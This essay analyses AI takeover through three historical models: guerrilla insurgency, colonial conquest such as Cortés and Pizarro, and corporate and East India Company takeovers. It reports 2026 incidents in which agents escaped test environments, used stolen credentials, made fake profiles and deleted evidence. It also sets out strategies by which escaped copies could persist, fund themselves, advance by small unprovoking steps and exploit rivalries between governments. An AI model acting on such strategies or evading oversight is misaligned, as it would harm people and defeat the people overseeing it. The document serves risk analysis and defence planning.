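The second is that new copies start faster than defenders remove old ones. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, and each week they start new copies equal to 10 per cent of their number. If defenders remove 8 per cent a week, the population grows by 2 per cent a week and reaches about 2,800 after a year. If defenders remove 12 per cent, it shrinks to about 350 in the same time. Slightly better policing can therefore turn growth into decline. But at that rate the last copy would take more than six years to disappear, just as defeated insurgencies fade slowly.

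The evidence on earnings is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about $32 a week left for other expenses. On a test built from real freelance projects, the leading agents they cite completed only 2.5 per cent. They argue that an agent need only be profitable at a few tasks, or some of the time, and warn that one trying to maximise revenue might find that illegal work pays better.

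Their figures date from April 2026 or earlier, and some of the other evidence has aged too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings and couldn't reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, and estimated that rogue replication would require handling tasks that take weeks. By November 2026, METR was reporting up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks. That is still less than a working week, but the gap has narrowed quickly.

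AI agents have begun to get out of their test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI models reached the internet from a closed testing area and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that agents had used a public wiki to message one another. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found agents built on Anthropic's Mythos model creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and deleting the evidence.

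Sceptics deny that these agents had aims of their own. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the agents did what they had been trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that "rogue" makes the agents sound human and obscures the real issues. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that models might seize computing power simply because training rewards them for solving problems by whatever means they can find.

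The sceptics have a good case about motive, so the incidents are weak evidence that AI systems would attempt a takeover. The incidents are better evidence about capability, because a copy that escapes while pursuing an assigned task is as hard to recover as one that escapes to be free. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment, which have both happened, from full escape, which remained hypothetical in October 2026. Nobody has yet had to fight an AI insurgency, because the insurgency model applies only after a full escape.

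### Years of warning

If AI takeover resembled a coup, defenders might have less than a day to respond and no second chance. In an insurgency, they would have years, and would see thefts, intrusions and shutdowns that they could learn from. Defenders have already learned something from the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face attack in an essay calling for slower AI development, and warned that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could be six to twelve months away.

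Incidents help only if people recognise what they are seeing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants, including current and former American officials, played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, the participants regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a wider conflict. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They couldn't do both, so their response depended on identifying the attacker.

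In the second half of the exercise, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could do this. The organisers wrote the rapid spread into the scenario, so the exercise can't show that it is likely. But the participants' response suggests that officials would have the same trouble identifying their targets as an army fighting guerrillas.

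An indiscriminate response could do more harm than the insurgents. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three drastic measures against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The first was to damage electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. The second was to shut down the internet, which would disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't work completely. The third was to release specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, but the specialised AI might also get out of control. Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable and that governments should plan together.

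He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Under the insurgency model, these seem to deserve more attention, as does the routine work of cutting off money and computing power. Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and requiring proof in sensitive settings that a user is human. They also suggest letting authorities freeze an agent's funds. Such measures would resemble cutting off an insurgency's sponsor, although an AI with many small sources of income would be harder to cut off than a group with one patron. A government that knowingly sheltered the copies would undermine these measures.

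Qu and colleagues doubt that central control can eliminate such agents, and write that it affects "prevalence, not existence". But prevalence matters a great deal for takeover, because a few hundred copies that barely cover their costs don't control human affairs. Qu and colleagues object that small numbers can have large effects, as early computer viruses did, but agents can cause damage and still be far from able to govern.

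The insurgency model therefore allows for an outcome that the coup model mostly leaves out, in which the AI neither wins nor disappears. Copies might persist for years, controlling some servers and perhaps extorting money, while most of life went on as before. People might even choose to tolerate the last few copies if the harm they did didn't justify the expense and effort of removing them. This would count as a draw in the datasets and would not add to the probability of a lasting takeover, but it might still be dangerous. Connable and Libicki note that "defeated" insurgents can hibernate until conditions improve, as Peru's Shining Path did.

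### Where copies differ from guerrillas

Guerrillas depend on civilians to feed them, hide them and keep quiet. Escaped copies of an AI would not need anyone's sympathy, so governments couldn't weaken them by winning people over. Attacks on civilians also tend to backfire on human insurgents, a risk that might restrain an AI less. But the copies would have no sympathisers to keep their secrets, and the owner of a hijacked server would normally report the intruder. Connable and Libicki regard civilians' willingness to inform as a sign that a government is succeeding. An AI could hire people, and Qu and colleagues point to a service that already lets agents do so for physical tasks. However, paid helpers might be quicker to defect than believers. On balance, the lack of a loyal population probably favours the defenders.

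Deleting one copy of an AI, however, achieves little if another has the same weights and memories, whereas killing an experienced guerrilla commander removes someone the movement may need years to replace. Copies could also take risks that would be suicidal for a person. But defenders could run a captured copy repeatedly to learn how the others behave, and participants in the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe wanted to be able to do this.

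Copies of the AI also need chips, electricity and usually a network connection. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, point out that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation and physics. These needs help the defenders most when the AI requires large data centres, which are few and easy to find. If it could run on ordinary computers, it would have far more places to hide.

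Time could favour either side. An escaped copy keeps the abilities it had when it left unless it can improve itself, which Qu and colleagues say AI systems can't yet do reliably. Meanwhile, developers keep producing stronger models that could help to hunt it. But in the common scenario, some of the developer's copies share the unintended aim, so defenders who used them to hunt the escaped copy would be relying on its allies.

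The largest difference is that humanity would have nowhere to withdraw to, whereas France could leave Algeria and still govern itself. People might tolerate some escaped copies, but they would have little reason to concede control to an AI merely because it had survived. To take over, the copies would have to become strong enough to defeat governments openly, or get help from copies working inside those governments. Lyall and Wilson note that some wars, including Vietnam, had both guerrilla and conventional phases. An AI insurgency would probably need a second phase too before it could end in takeover, and the outcome of that phase would depend on how much stronger the AI had become.

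## Takeover as colonial conquest

In a colonial conquest, an outside force takes over a society that has never faced it before. AI systems that began with few resources and then beat governments openly would resemble conquerors more than guerrillas. Whether they could win depends on how large an advantage they would need. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that a fairly small advantage might be enough. He based his case on three European expeditions of the early sixteenth century.

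### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, hoping to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of over 200,000 people, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him. He marched to the coast, defeated it and added the survivors to his army. When Tenochtitlan rebelled, he fought his way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a rival city-state. In May 1521 he began his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, and won.

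Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a peaceful meeting, killed his retinue and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave orders through him. Then he killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. Pizarro's puppet ruler, Manco Inca, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the city. The Spanish also fought one another, and they didn't fully control the region until 1572.

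Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and no help from plague or civil war, while his enemies were richer, far more numerous and sometimes better supplied with cannons.

### Modest advantages

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains part of this. The Spanish had steel, horses and gunpowder, and the Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and guns. But he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa.

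He draws four lessons, each about something the conquerors managed without:

| What the conquerors lacked | Kokotajlo's evidence | What he infers about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A large share of the world's resources | Cortés had about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan | An AI could win through human allies, whom it advises and eventually rules |
| An overwhelming advantage in technology or cunning | Spanish soldiers could still be killed, and Portuguese technology was close to that of their enemies | Better software for drones, hacking and persuasion might be enough |
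| Knowledge of their targets | Cortés had heard only rumours of a rich empire | An AI that knew little at first could learn as it went |
| Unity | Cortés fought the men sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war | AI systems could compete with one another and still conquer |

He concludes that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances, without godlike technology such as swarms of self-replicating robots. He was replying to the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined.

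The weakest step in Kokotajlo's argument is substituting intelligence for experience. He attributes the conquerors' cunning to their practice at conquest, but concedes that no AI would have practice at taking over the world. He suggests that superior intelligence might give it the same benefit, which is plausible but can't be inferred from the conquests. He also argues that if the Europeans had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. That follows only if their modest technology then explains their success. If they won because of disease or their opponents' quarrels, a small AI would need similar luck.

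Some readers objected that he had understated the technology, since Indigenous American armies had nothing like cavalry or steel armour. He replied that the advantage looked modest before the fighting and proved large only in battle. Someone comparing armies in 1519 might have dismissed it, and someone comparing an AI's drones with ordinary ones might make the same mistake.

### The dispute over disease

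The main objection, made by Matthew Barnett and other commenters, was that smallpox and other Old World diseases had destroyed American societies and that the conquerors mostly took advantage of the collapse. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war. In Africa, where people already had some immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans failed to conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs.

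Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that even enormous losses among the defenders would leave most of the attackers' success unexplained. If defenders outnumber attackers by 10,000 to one and disease kills nine in ten defenders, the attackers are still outnumbered 1,000 to one.

This treats a society's strength as proportional to its population. Barnett thought that a society that had lost nine-tenths of its people would barely function, because its chain of command would collapse. If the survivors could organise only a hundredth as well as before, the effective odds would fall from 1,000:1 to 10:1, and a small advantage in weapons might then be enough. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how badly mass death damages coordination. The first epidemics also probably killed closer to half the population than nine-tenths, which weakens Barnett's argument but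 does not settle the disagreement.

Kokotajlo first added the caveat that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down his expectations before reading the first history and scored them afterwards. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent, partly because he had ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived and partly because the disease also ravaged Tlaxcala, his most important ally.

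Recording predictions in advance was good practice, but he judged the results himself and some of the questions were vague. The larger problem is the book, a nineteenth-century history by William Prescott. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books that reject Prescott's picture of a few resourceful Europeans overcoming an empire. Dyck also warns that many histories of the conquest simply rework Cortés's letters, and Cortés had strong reasons to exaggerate his control of Mexico before the rebellion.

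Recent historians don't support the commenters either. Dyck groups disease with technology among the popular explanations that these eight books move away from. Covey's history of the fall of the Incas plays down both, and describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Most of the books emphasise the indigenous people who fought alongside the Spanish. Kokotajlo was probably right to doubt that disease explains everything, but the histories now considered most authoritative don't support his original explanation.

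### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had chosen his three cases because they succeeded. He replied that the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas and both fell at the first attempt, so the conquistadors' victories were not a few successes among many failures.

Other expeditions fared much worse. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, took about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Juan Ponce de León had died in 1521 of a wound he received while trying to settle Florida. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with more than 600 men and spent years marching through what is now the south-eastern United States. He died on the way, and about half his men reached Mexico, having gained nothing. Pedro de Alvarado, who had served under Cortés, tried to take the northern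 part of the Inca empire in 1534. According to Dyck, he led his expedition through a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes and found that a rival Spaniard had got there first.

In Yucatán, the Spanish needed three campaigns between 1527 and the 1540s to secure the north of the peninsula, and the last independent Maya kingdom in the region survived until 1697. Albuquerque had not completed his plan by 1513 either, although Kokotajlo says he had. That year he attacked Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, but his scaling ladders broke and he had to withdraw. He did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

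The success rate depends on which of these cases belong to the class and on what counts as one attempt:

| Class | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attacks on the Aztec and Inca empires | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Those two, plus Albuquerque's whole campaign | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Those three, plus Ponce de León, Narváez, de Soto and Alvarado | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| As above, but with Goa, Malacca, Hormuz and Aden as separate attempts, plus three campaigns in Yucatán | 6 | 13 | 46% |
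| The same 13, if only taking a whole empire counts as success | 2 | 13 | 15% |

This list includes only famous expeditions, so none of the rates is a sound estimate for conquistadors in general. Kokotajlo later guessed that there were one or two failures of similar size for every success, which would put the success rate between 33 and 50 per cent.

Even a 15 per cent success rate would be alarming for forces this small, so the failures don't refute his claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but they are stronger evidence against his explanation. De Soto had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, and Alvarado had been one of Cortés's main lieutenants. Both had steel, horses and first-hand experience of conquering an empire, and de Soto had more men than either Cortés or Pizarro had started with. If technology and cunning were enough, de Soto should have done well.

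De Soto lacked a suitable target. Mexico and Peru each had an emperor to seize, and subjects or rivals who wanted the emperor gone. He met many smaller societies instead, and capturing one chief gave him no control over the next. A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* makes the same point about the Maya, who were more fragmented than the Aztecs and therefore harder to conquer. Small forces seem to do best against large, centralised states whose people are badly divided.

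### Who conquered whom

By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in the final assault. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so they vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, but the two armies may have been about equal in size.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Dyck recounts that Restall has since criticised his own use of the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often recruited the Spaniards rather than the other way round. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* complained that earlier historians had already dismantled many of Restall's myths and that some were straw men. This complaint about originality suggests that the view that local fighters were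 important was not fringe even when the book was new.

Restall's account supports Kokotajlo on one point by presenting the conquistadors as independent adventurers rather than soldiers of the Spanish crown. But it makes their diplomacy look less brilliant, because the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight an old enemy and didn't need a cunning foreigner to persuade them. They seem to have judged the war correctly but misjudged what would follow it.

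Two political scientists extend the argument beyond the Americas. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman argues that before about 1800 Europeans had no general military superiority over the great powers of Asia and Africa. They gained footholds by keeping to the sea, deferring to strong rulers and relying on local partners. On this view, Albuquerque's ports were a marginal success in a region that others still dominated. In *Networks of Domination* (2014), Paul MacDonald argues that conquerors did best where they already had social ties to local elites, who could supply them with collaborators.

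If Sharman and MacDonald are right, a conqueror's strength is a poor predictor of success unless we also know who would help. This weakens Kokotajlo's first lesson less than the others, because he too expected an AI to win through human allies. But we would then judge an AI's prospects by how many people and institutions would work with it, and why, rather than by how far ahead its technology was.

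### Conquest since 1945

Whole countries now rarely disappear by conquest. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) found that such conquest was fairly common before 1945 and almost stopped afterwards, which she attributes largely to an international norm against it. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that states kept seizing territory but took smaller pieces, often where they hoped the victim would give way rather than fight.

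Using conquests since 1945 as the reference class would therefore give an AI a very low chance of success. That estimate is reasonable if whatever has prevented conquest would also stop an AI. A norm against conquest works partly by making governments fear for their reputation, trade and alliances, which an AI might not care about. But outside powers also enforce the norm, and they would have an even stronger reason to reverse a conquest by an AI, provided they recognised it in time and could still fight.

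Altman's findings suggest that an AI might avoid provoking a war or a general shutdown by taking control of one system or institution at a time, with no single step serious enough to justify either response. This would look unlike Cortés's assault on Tenochtitlan, so defenders might wait for an assault that never happens.

### The Aztecs and the gun

The best-known recent use of the comparison is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, they ask readers to imagine Aztecs confidently awaiting the Spanish. An Aztec warrior could not have guessed that the newcomers had "a stick where they point it at you and you die" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*). On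 this analogy, we should expect a superintelligence to attack with technology that we can't foresee.

Yudkowsky and Soares thus use the same conquest for almost the opposite purpose from Kokotajlo, because they need the technological gap to have been too wide for the Aztecs to understand, while he needs it to have been fairly narrow. The history fits his version better. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo ranked guns fourth among the Spaniards' technologies, behind horses, steel armour and steel weapons, and thought that hand-held guns hadn't mattered much. The Aztecs also learned quickly how cannons and cavalry worked, although they lost several battles while doing so. They never quite mastered the pike, a long spear that could have stopped the horses, even though it was easy to understand.

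The comparison does support the more limited claim that defenders can suffer badly when they first face an unfamiliar weapon, and that someone who can't name the weapon in advance shouldn't conclude that there isn't one. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, thinks the chapter makes this point well, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know which method an AI would use. *Book Review*, also sympathetic, argues that an AI would win even without exotic inventions, a view close to Kokotajlo's.

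Other reviewers objected to the book's reliance on parables and analogies. Johnson finds its vagueness about how people would die a weak argument, and quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who called the parables and analogies "a poor substitute for arguments". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that some examples don't quite make sense, and Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) quotes a critic who found that the parables, including the Aztec one, sometimes read like gibberish. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers such stories in place of evidence. Five years earlier, Barnett had objected more specifically to Kokotajlo's essay, arguing that a precedent is useless until we know what caused its outcome.

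Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, gives the most useful reply because he challenges the outcome as well as the style. He thinks historical analogies are informative but can suggest mistaken parallels, and he points out that intelligence isn't the same as power. A superintelligence would face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help stop it. The Aztec comparison can't show that it would beat them all, since the Spanish won only with a great deal of help.

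### An AI that divides its opponents

In the common scenario, the copies with an unintended aim would be the conquerors, and the developer, its customers and the world's governments would be the divided empire. The copies would exploit their rivalries rather than attack everyone at once. They might offer one government a decisive advantage over its rival, or help one company ruin another, and become indispensable to both sides. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

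A government might accept such help even if it distrusted the AI. Suppose it thinks a rival has a 60 per cent chance of subjugating it if it fights alone. With the AI's help it would certainly win, but the AI might then betray it, with probability b. If independence is all it cares about, it compares a 40 per cent chance of staying independent without the AI to a chance of 1 − b with it, and accepts whenever

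1 − b > 0.4, or b < 0.6

So the government would accept help from an AI that it thought more likely than not to betray it. The rival government might reason the same way, and the AI could then hold a strong position on both sides. If the two governments trusted each other enough to refuse together, neither would need the help. The Tlaxcalans were in roughly this position, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them.

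The model therefore implies that easing conflict between human groups would be one of the best defences. In coups and insurgencies, the defenders' main problem is finding out who is on the other side. Better monitoring would have done little to stop the Tlaxcalans from joining the Spaniards, because they could already see the Spaniards clearly and chose to work with them.

Divisions among the AI systems might protect people too. Kokotajlo is astonished that the conquistadors won while betraying one another, and expects AI systems to manage the same. *Book Review* is less sure, and concedes that events would look different if other AI systems of similar ability opposed the one trying to take over. The history is of limited help here because Pizarro's men fought a civil war over who should have Peru, but none of the factions wanted to give it back to the Incas. Rival AI systems would protect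 people only if at least some of them cared about human control.

### Why conquests last

A lasting takeover looks more likely under the conquest model than under the coup model. Many juntas fall within months or years, but Spain ruled Mexico for 300 years and Portugal held Goa until 1961. To illustrate with invented figures, a regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling each year has a 12 per cent chance of surviving for 20 years (0.9²⁰), while one with a 1 per cent annual chance of falling has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰).

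Conquerors had several advantages that coup plotters lack. They could call on men, ships and weapons from a homeland that the conquered people couldn't reach. They removed or absorbed the old rulers, so there was soon nobody to restore to power. In the Americas, epidemics continued to reduce the population, which probably made later revolts harder even if it didn't decide the first battles.

Conquest was rarely as quick or complete as the famous dates suggest. Dyck reports Restall's view that the Spanish conquest was still unfinished at the end of the sixteenth century. In Guatemala the Kaqchikel Maya, who had first sided with the Spanish, rebelled twice. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for only 28 years. Conquests also look lasting partly because we tend to call an invasion a conquest only if the invaders stayed. They would look less durable if we counted every initial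 victory. Albuquerque lost Goa within months of first capturing it in 1510, and Cortés was driven from Tenochtitlan after appearing to control it.

In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo proposed a more careful test of when a conquest becomes final. It is final once the defenders have no realistic chance of removing the invaders, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. By this test, Peru was probably not lost when Pizarro captured Atahualpa in 1532, because Manco Inca's later rebellion destroyed several Spanish columns and came close to succeeding. It may have been lost when that rebellion failed.

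The same test could apply to AI. People might lose any chance of regaining control without noticing at the time, and go on living much as before for years. They might also have a second or third chance after an apparent defeat, as the Incas did. These chances would depend on people keeping some weapons, communications and industry that the AI didn't control.

### Is an AI an outsider?

Cortés came from a society that the Aztecs had never seen and could not affect, so they had no chance to examine him before he landed or to change what he wanted. An AI's developers, by contrast, would have chosen its training data, tested it and owned the computers it ran on. Kraus points out that engineers can pause an AI's training, check how it is going and devise clever tests, and that they have to build products that are useful and legal.

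The AI would also lack a distant homeland, which did much to make colonial rule last. The Aztecs could not attack Spain, but the AI's supplies would come from inside the countries it was trying to conquer until it had secured its own industrial base.

The AI has a much greater advantage in knowledge than the Spanish had. Kokotajlo's third lesson is that conquerors can win despite knowing very little, and his example is an AI that escapes its training environment having worked out only a few facts about its creators. But today's models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including histories of conquest. Their developers know far less about them because, as Kraus explains, nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights. In this respect, people might be worse off than the Aztecs, whose scouts, according to Kokotajlo, sent excellent reports on Cortés from the moment he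 arrived.

Forewarning can make up for some of that. By Kokotajlo's account, the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, and they let Pizarro past their forts and came unarmed to meet him. Dutch traders had warned Japan that an American fleet was coming before it arrived in 1853, and Japan had followed events abroad for years. It kept its independence, although its government fell 15 years later. People today have read about Cortés and Pizarro and have argued for years about AI takeover, so their position is closer to Japan's than to the Incas'. But warnings are of limited use if rival governments hear them and still decide they need the AI's help.

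An AI would thus have an insider's access and supplies, and would resemble an outsider mainly in its aims and abilities. Its future subjects would have built it, paid for it and let it into their own institutions, so the conquistadors are a poor match. A chartered trading company such as the English East India Company may be a better one.

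## Takeover by a company

Comparisons between AI takeover and companies draw on three different cases, which lead to different conclusions about AI. Most people who hear of a corporate takeover think of one firm buying another whose directors don't want to sell. Courts can block or reverse such a purchase. The East India Company ruled much of India for about a century, and Parliament eventually brought it under control, though the people it ruled could not. Some writers instead compare AI systems to large firms in general, because a firm can pursue aims that none of its members hold. A firm can therefore drift away from what people want without anyone having taken it over.

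### Buying a firm whose board refuses

A company's shareholders own it and elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers. If the board rejects a bid, the bidder can appeal to the shareholders. In a tender offer, the bidder offers to buy their shares directly, usually above the market price. In a proxy fight, the bidder asks them to vote its own candidates onto the board. Paramount Skydance tried both, and also sued, in order to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery (Kirman, Goldfeld and Tetelbaum, *Current Developments in Takeover Law and Practice*, 2026). Warner's board had agreed to sell the company's studios and streaming businesses to Netflix for $82.7 billion, but changed its mind when Paramount offered $110 billion for the whole company.

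Boards have two defences that work best together. A poison pill lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a steep discount once the bidder's stake passes a threshold, which makes the purchase prohibitively expensive. The board can remove the pill, so the bidder tries to replace the board. A staggered board slows this down because only about a third of the directors face election each year, so the bidder must usually win two annual elections to gain a majority.

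In 1995 the software firm Lotus had a poison pill, but its shareholders could replace all its directors at once. Lotus gave in to IBM within a week. The medical-device maker Circon already had a staggered board when U.S. Surgical bid for it in 1996, and it immediately adopted a pill. U.S. Surgical won two board seats the next year, but dropped the bid in 1998 after agreeing to sell itself to Tyco, which avoided hostile deals.

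Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian's *The Powerful Anti-takeover Force of Staggered Boards* (NBER, 2002) reports that a staggered board that bidders can't get around raises a target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 per cent. Some of the remaining targets sell to a friendlier buyer instead of the original bidder. MinterEllison's *Hostile takeover bids* reports that 17 of 46 hostile bids in Australia between 2015 and 2017 succeeded (37 per cent), compared with 24 of 29 friendly ones (83 per cent). HSF Kramer's *Towns under siege…hostile takeover bids one year on* (2017) gives a success rate of around 20 per cent for Australian bids that the board opposed throughout, and 100 per cent for those where it changed its advice. But boards often change their advice because the bidder has raised its price or is about to win anyway, so the advice may not have caused the success.

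These rates also depend on what counts as hostile. *Hostile Takeovers?* suggests that the distinction between hostile and friendly offers largely reflects negotiating strategy. White & Case's *The year of the bear hug* examines British bidders who announced their approaches publicly to put pressure on boards. These bidders raised their price by a median of 18.5 per cent before the board recommended the offer. Paramount's bid counts as a hostile success only if we classify bids by how they began, because it ended as a friendly deal.

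None of these rates should be used for AI takeover, because a hostile acquisition depends on a legal system that both sides obey. A defeated board hands over the offices, passwords and bank accounts because a court would otherwise force it to. Courts can also step in afterwards. After Nexstar bought the broadcaster TEGNA, state attorneys general and private litigants went to court to stop it from combining the two businesses. If copies of the AI in the common scenario bought a company through a human front, a government could freeze the shares and cancel the votes, but only while its courts and police still worked without the AI's cooperation. A hostile acquisition could therefore be a step towards takeover, but it isn't a model of the whole takeover.

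Tender offers show how a group can sell something its members would rather keep. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it stays independent. A bidder offers $90 a share, provided that a majority accept, and plans to pay the remaining shareholders only $70 once it has control. A small shareholder can't affect the result. If the bid fails, accepting costs him nothing, because the offer lapses. If it succeeds, he gets $90 by accepting and $70 by refusing. So everyone accepts and loses $10 a share. A separate vote on the bid solves the problem, because a shareholder can vote against it without risking the lower price.

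Like rival governments that accept help from an AI they distrust, firms in the common scenario could be under pressure to give the AI more authority than they thought wise. A joint refusal would help, but an agreement between rivals is much harder to organise than a shareholder vote.

Contested takeovers also account for only a small share of changes in corporate control. Hostile and unsolicited deals made up about 7.5 per cent of global merger activity in 2025, according to Kirman and colleagues. *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that activist investors, who buy a stake and press for changes, won 25 board seats in the first part of 2026, 24 of them by settlement rather than a contested vote. An AI with something to bargain with might also gain authority by agreement, and nobody would record that as an attempted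 takeover.

### From trade to taxes

The East India Company gained its most valuable right by agreement, although it was backed by an army. It was a company-state, a chartered trading company that raised armies, taxed and governed. Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman argue in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) that European rulers relied on such companies because they lacked the money and reach to expand overseas themselves. Rulers granted the companies monopolies and the right to make war and treaties, and private investors paid for the ships.

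Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600, and for a century and a half it mainly traded. In the 1680s it went to war with the Mughal empire, lost, and had to pay a fine and beg the emperor's pardon. It then went back to trading from its fortified ports. In 1757, Robert Clive's small force beat the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his troops during the battle. The company made Mir Jafar the new nawab and collected large payments from him.

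In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for a yearly tribute. The Company could now use local taxes to buy Indian goods and pay Indian soldiers, so each conquest helped to pay for the next. By the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 men. Little had changed formally, since Bengal still had a nawab and the Company issued coins in the Mughal emperor's name until 1835.

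An AI in the common scenario would start from a similar position, as a supplier with paying customers and privileged access. It might then take on work that governments find difficult, such as collecting taxes or running military logistics, until they couldn't manage without it. The East India Company shows that a supplier can become a ruler, but not that this is likely, because most chartered companies never got that far. The Dutch West India Company went bankrupt, and the Royal African Company lost its monopoly.

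### Who could take the power back

The Company remained subject to the British government despite its success in India. By 1772 it was nearly bankrupt. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and, in the Regulating Act of 1773, named a governor-general and council to run Bengal. The India Act of 1784 created a board of ministers who could overrule the directors on political and military matters. The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 the Crown took over its remaining powers in 1858.

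Britain could do this because the Company still depended on it. Its directors and shareholders lived there, Parliament had to renew its charter, and its trade relied on the Royal Navy. Other company-states also lost their powers to governments. The Dutch state took over the Dutch East India Company in the 1790s, and the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its territory to Canada in 1870. No major company-state overthrew the government that had chartered it.

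Control from Britain was slow and patchy, however. Eight years passed between the revenue grant and the first Act, and another 85 before the Company stopped governing. The Act of 1784 declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes, but the Company's governors went on to conquer much of India. Letters between London and Calcutta often took six months each way, so the directors might hear of a war only after it was over.

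These reforms didn't reverse the takeover for the people the Company ruled. A famine in 1769–70 killed a third of Bengal's population, by one contemporary estimate, while the Company went on collecting taxes. Bengalis had no vote in Parliament and no say over the charter. The rebellion of 1857 helped end Company rule, but the Crown took over, and British rule lasted until 1947, 190 years after Plassey.

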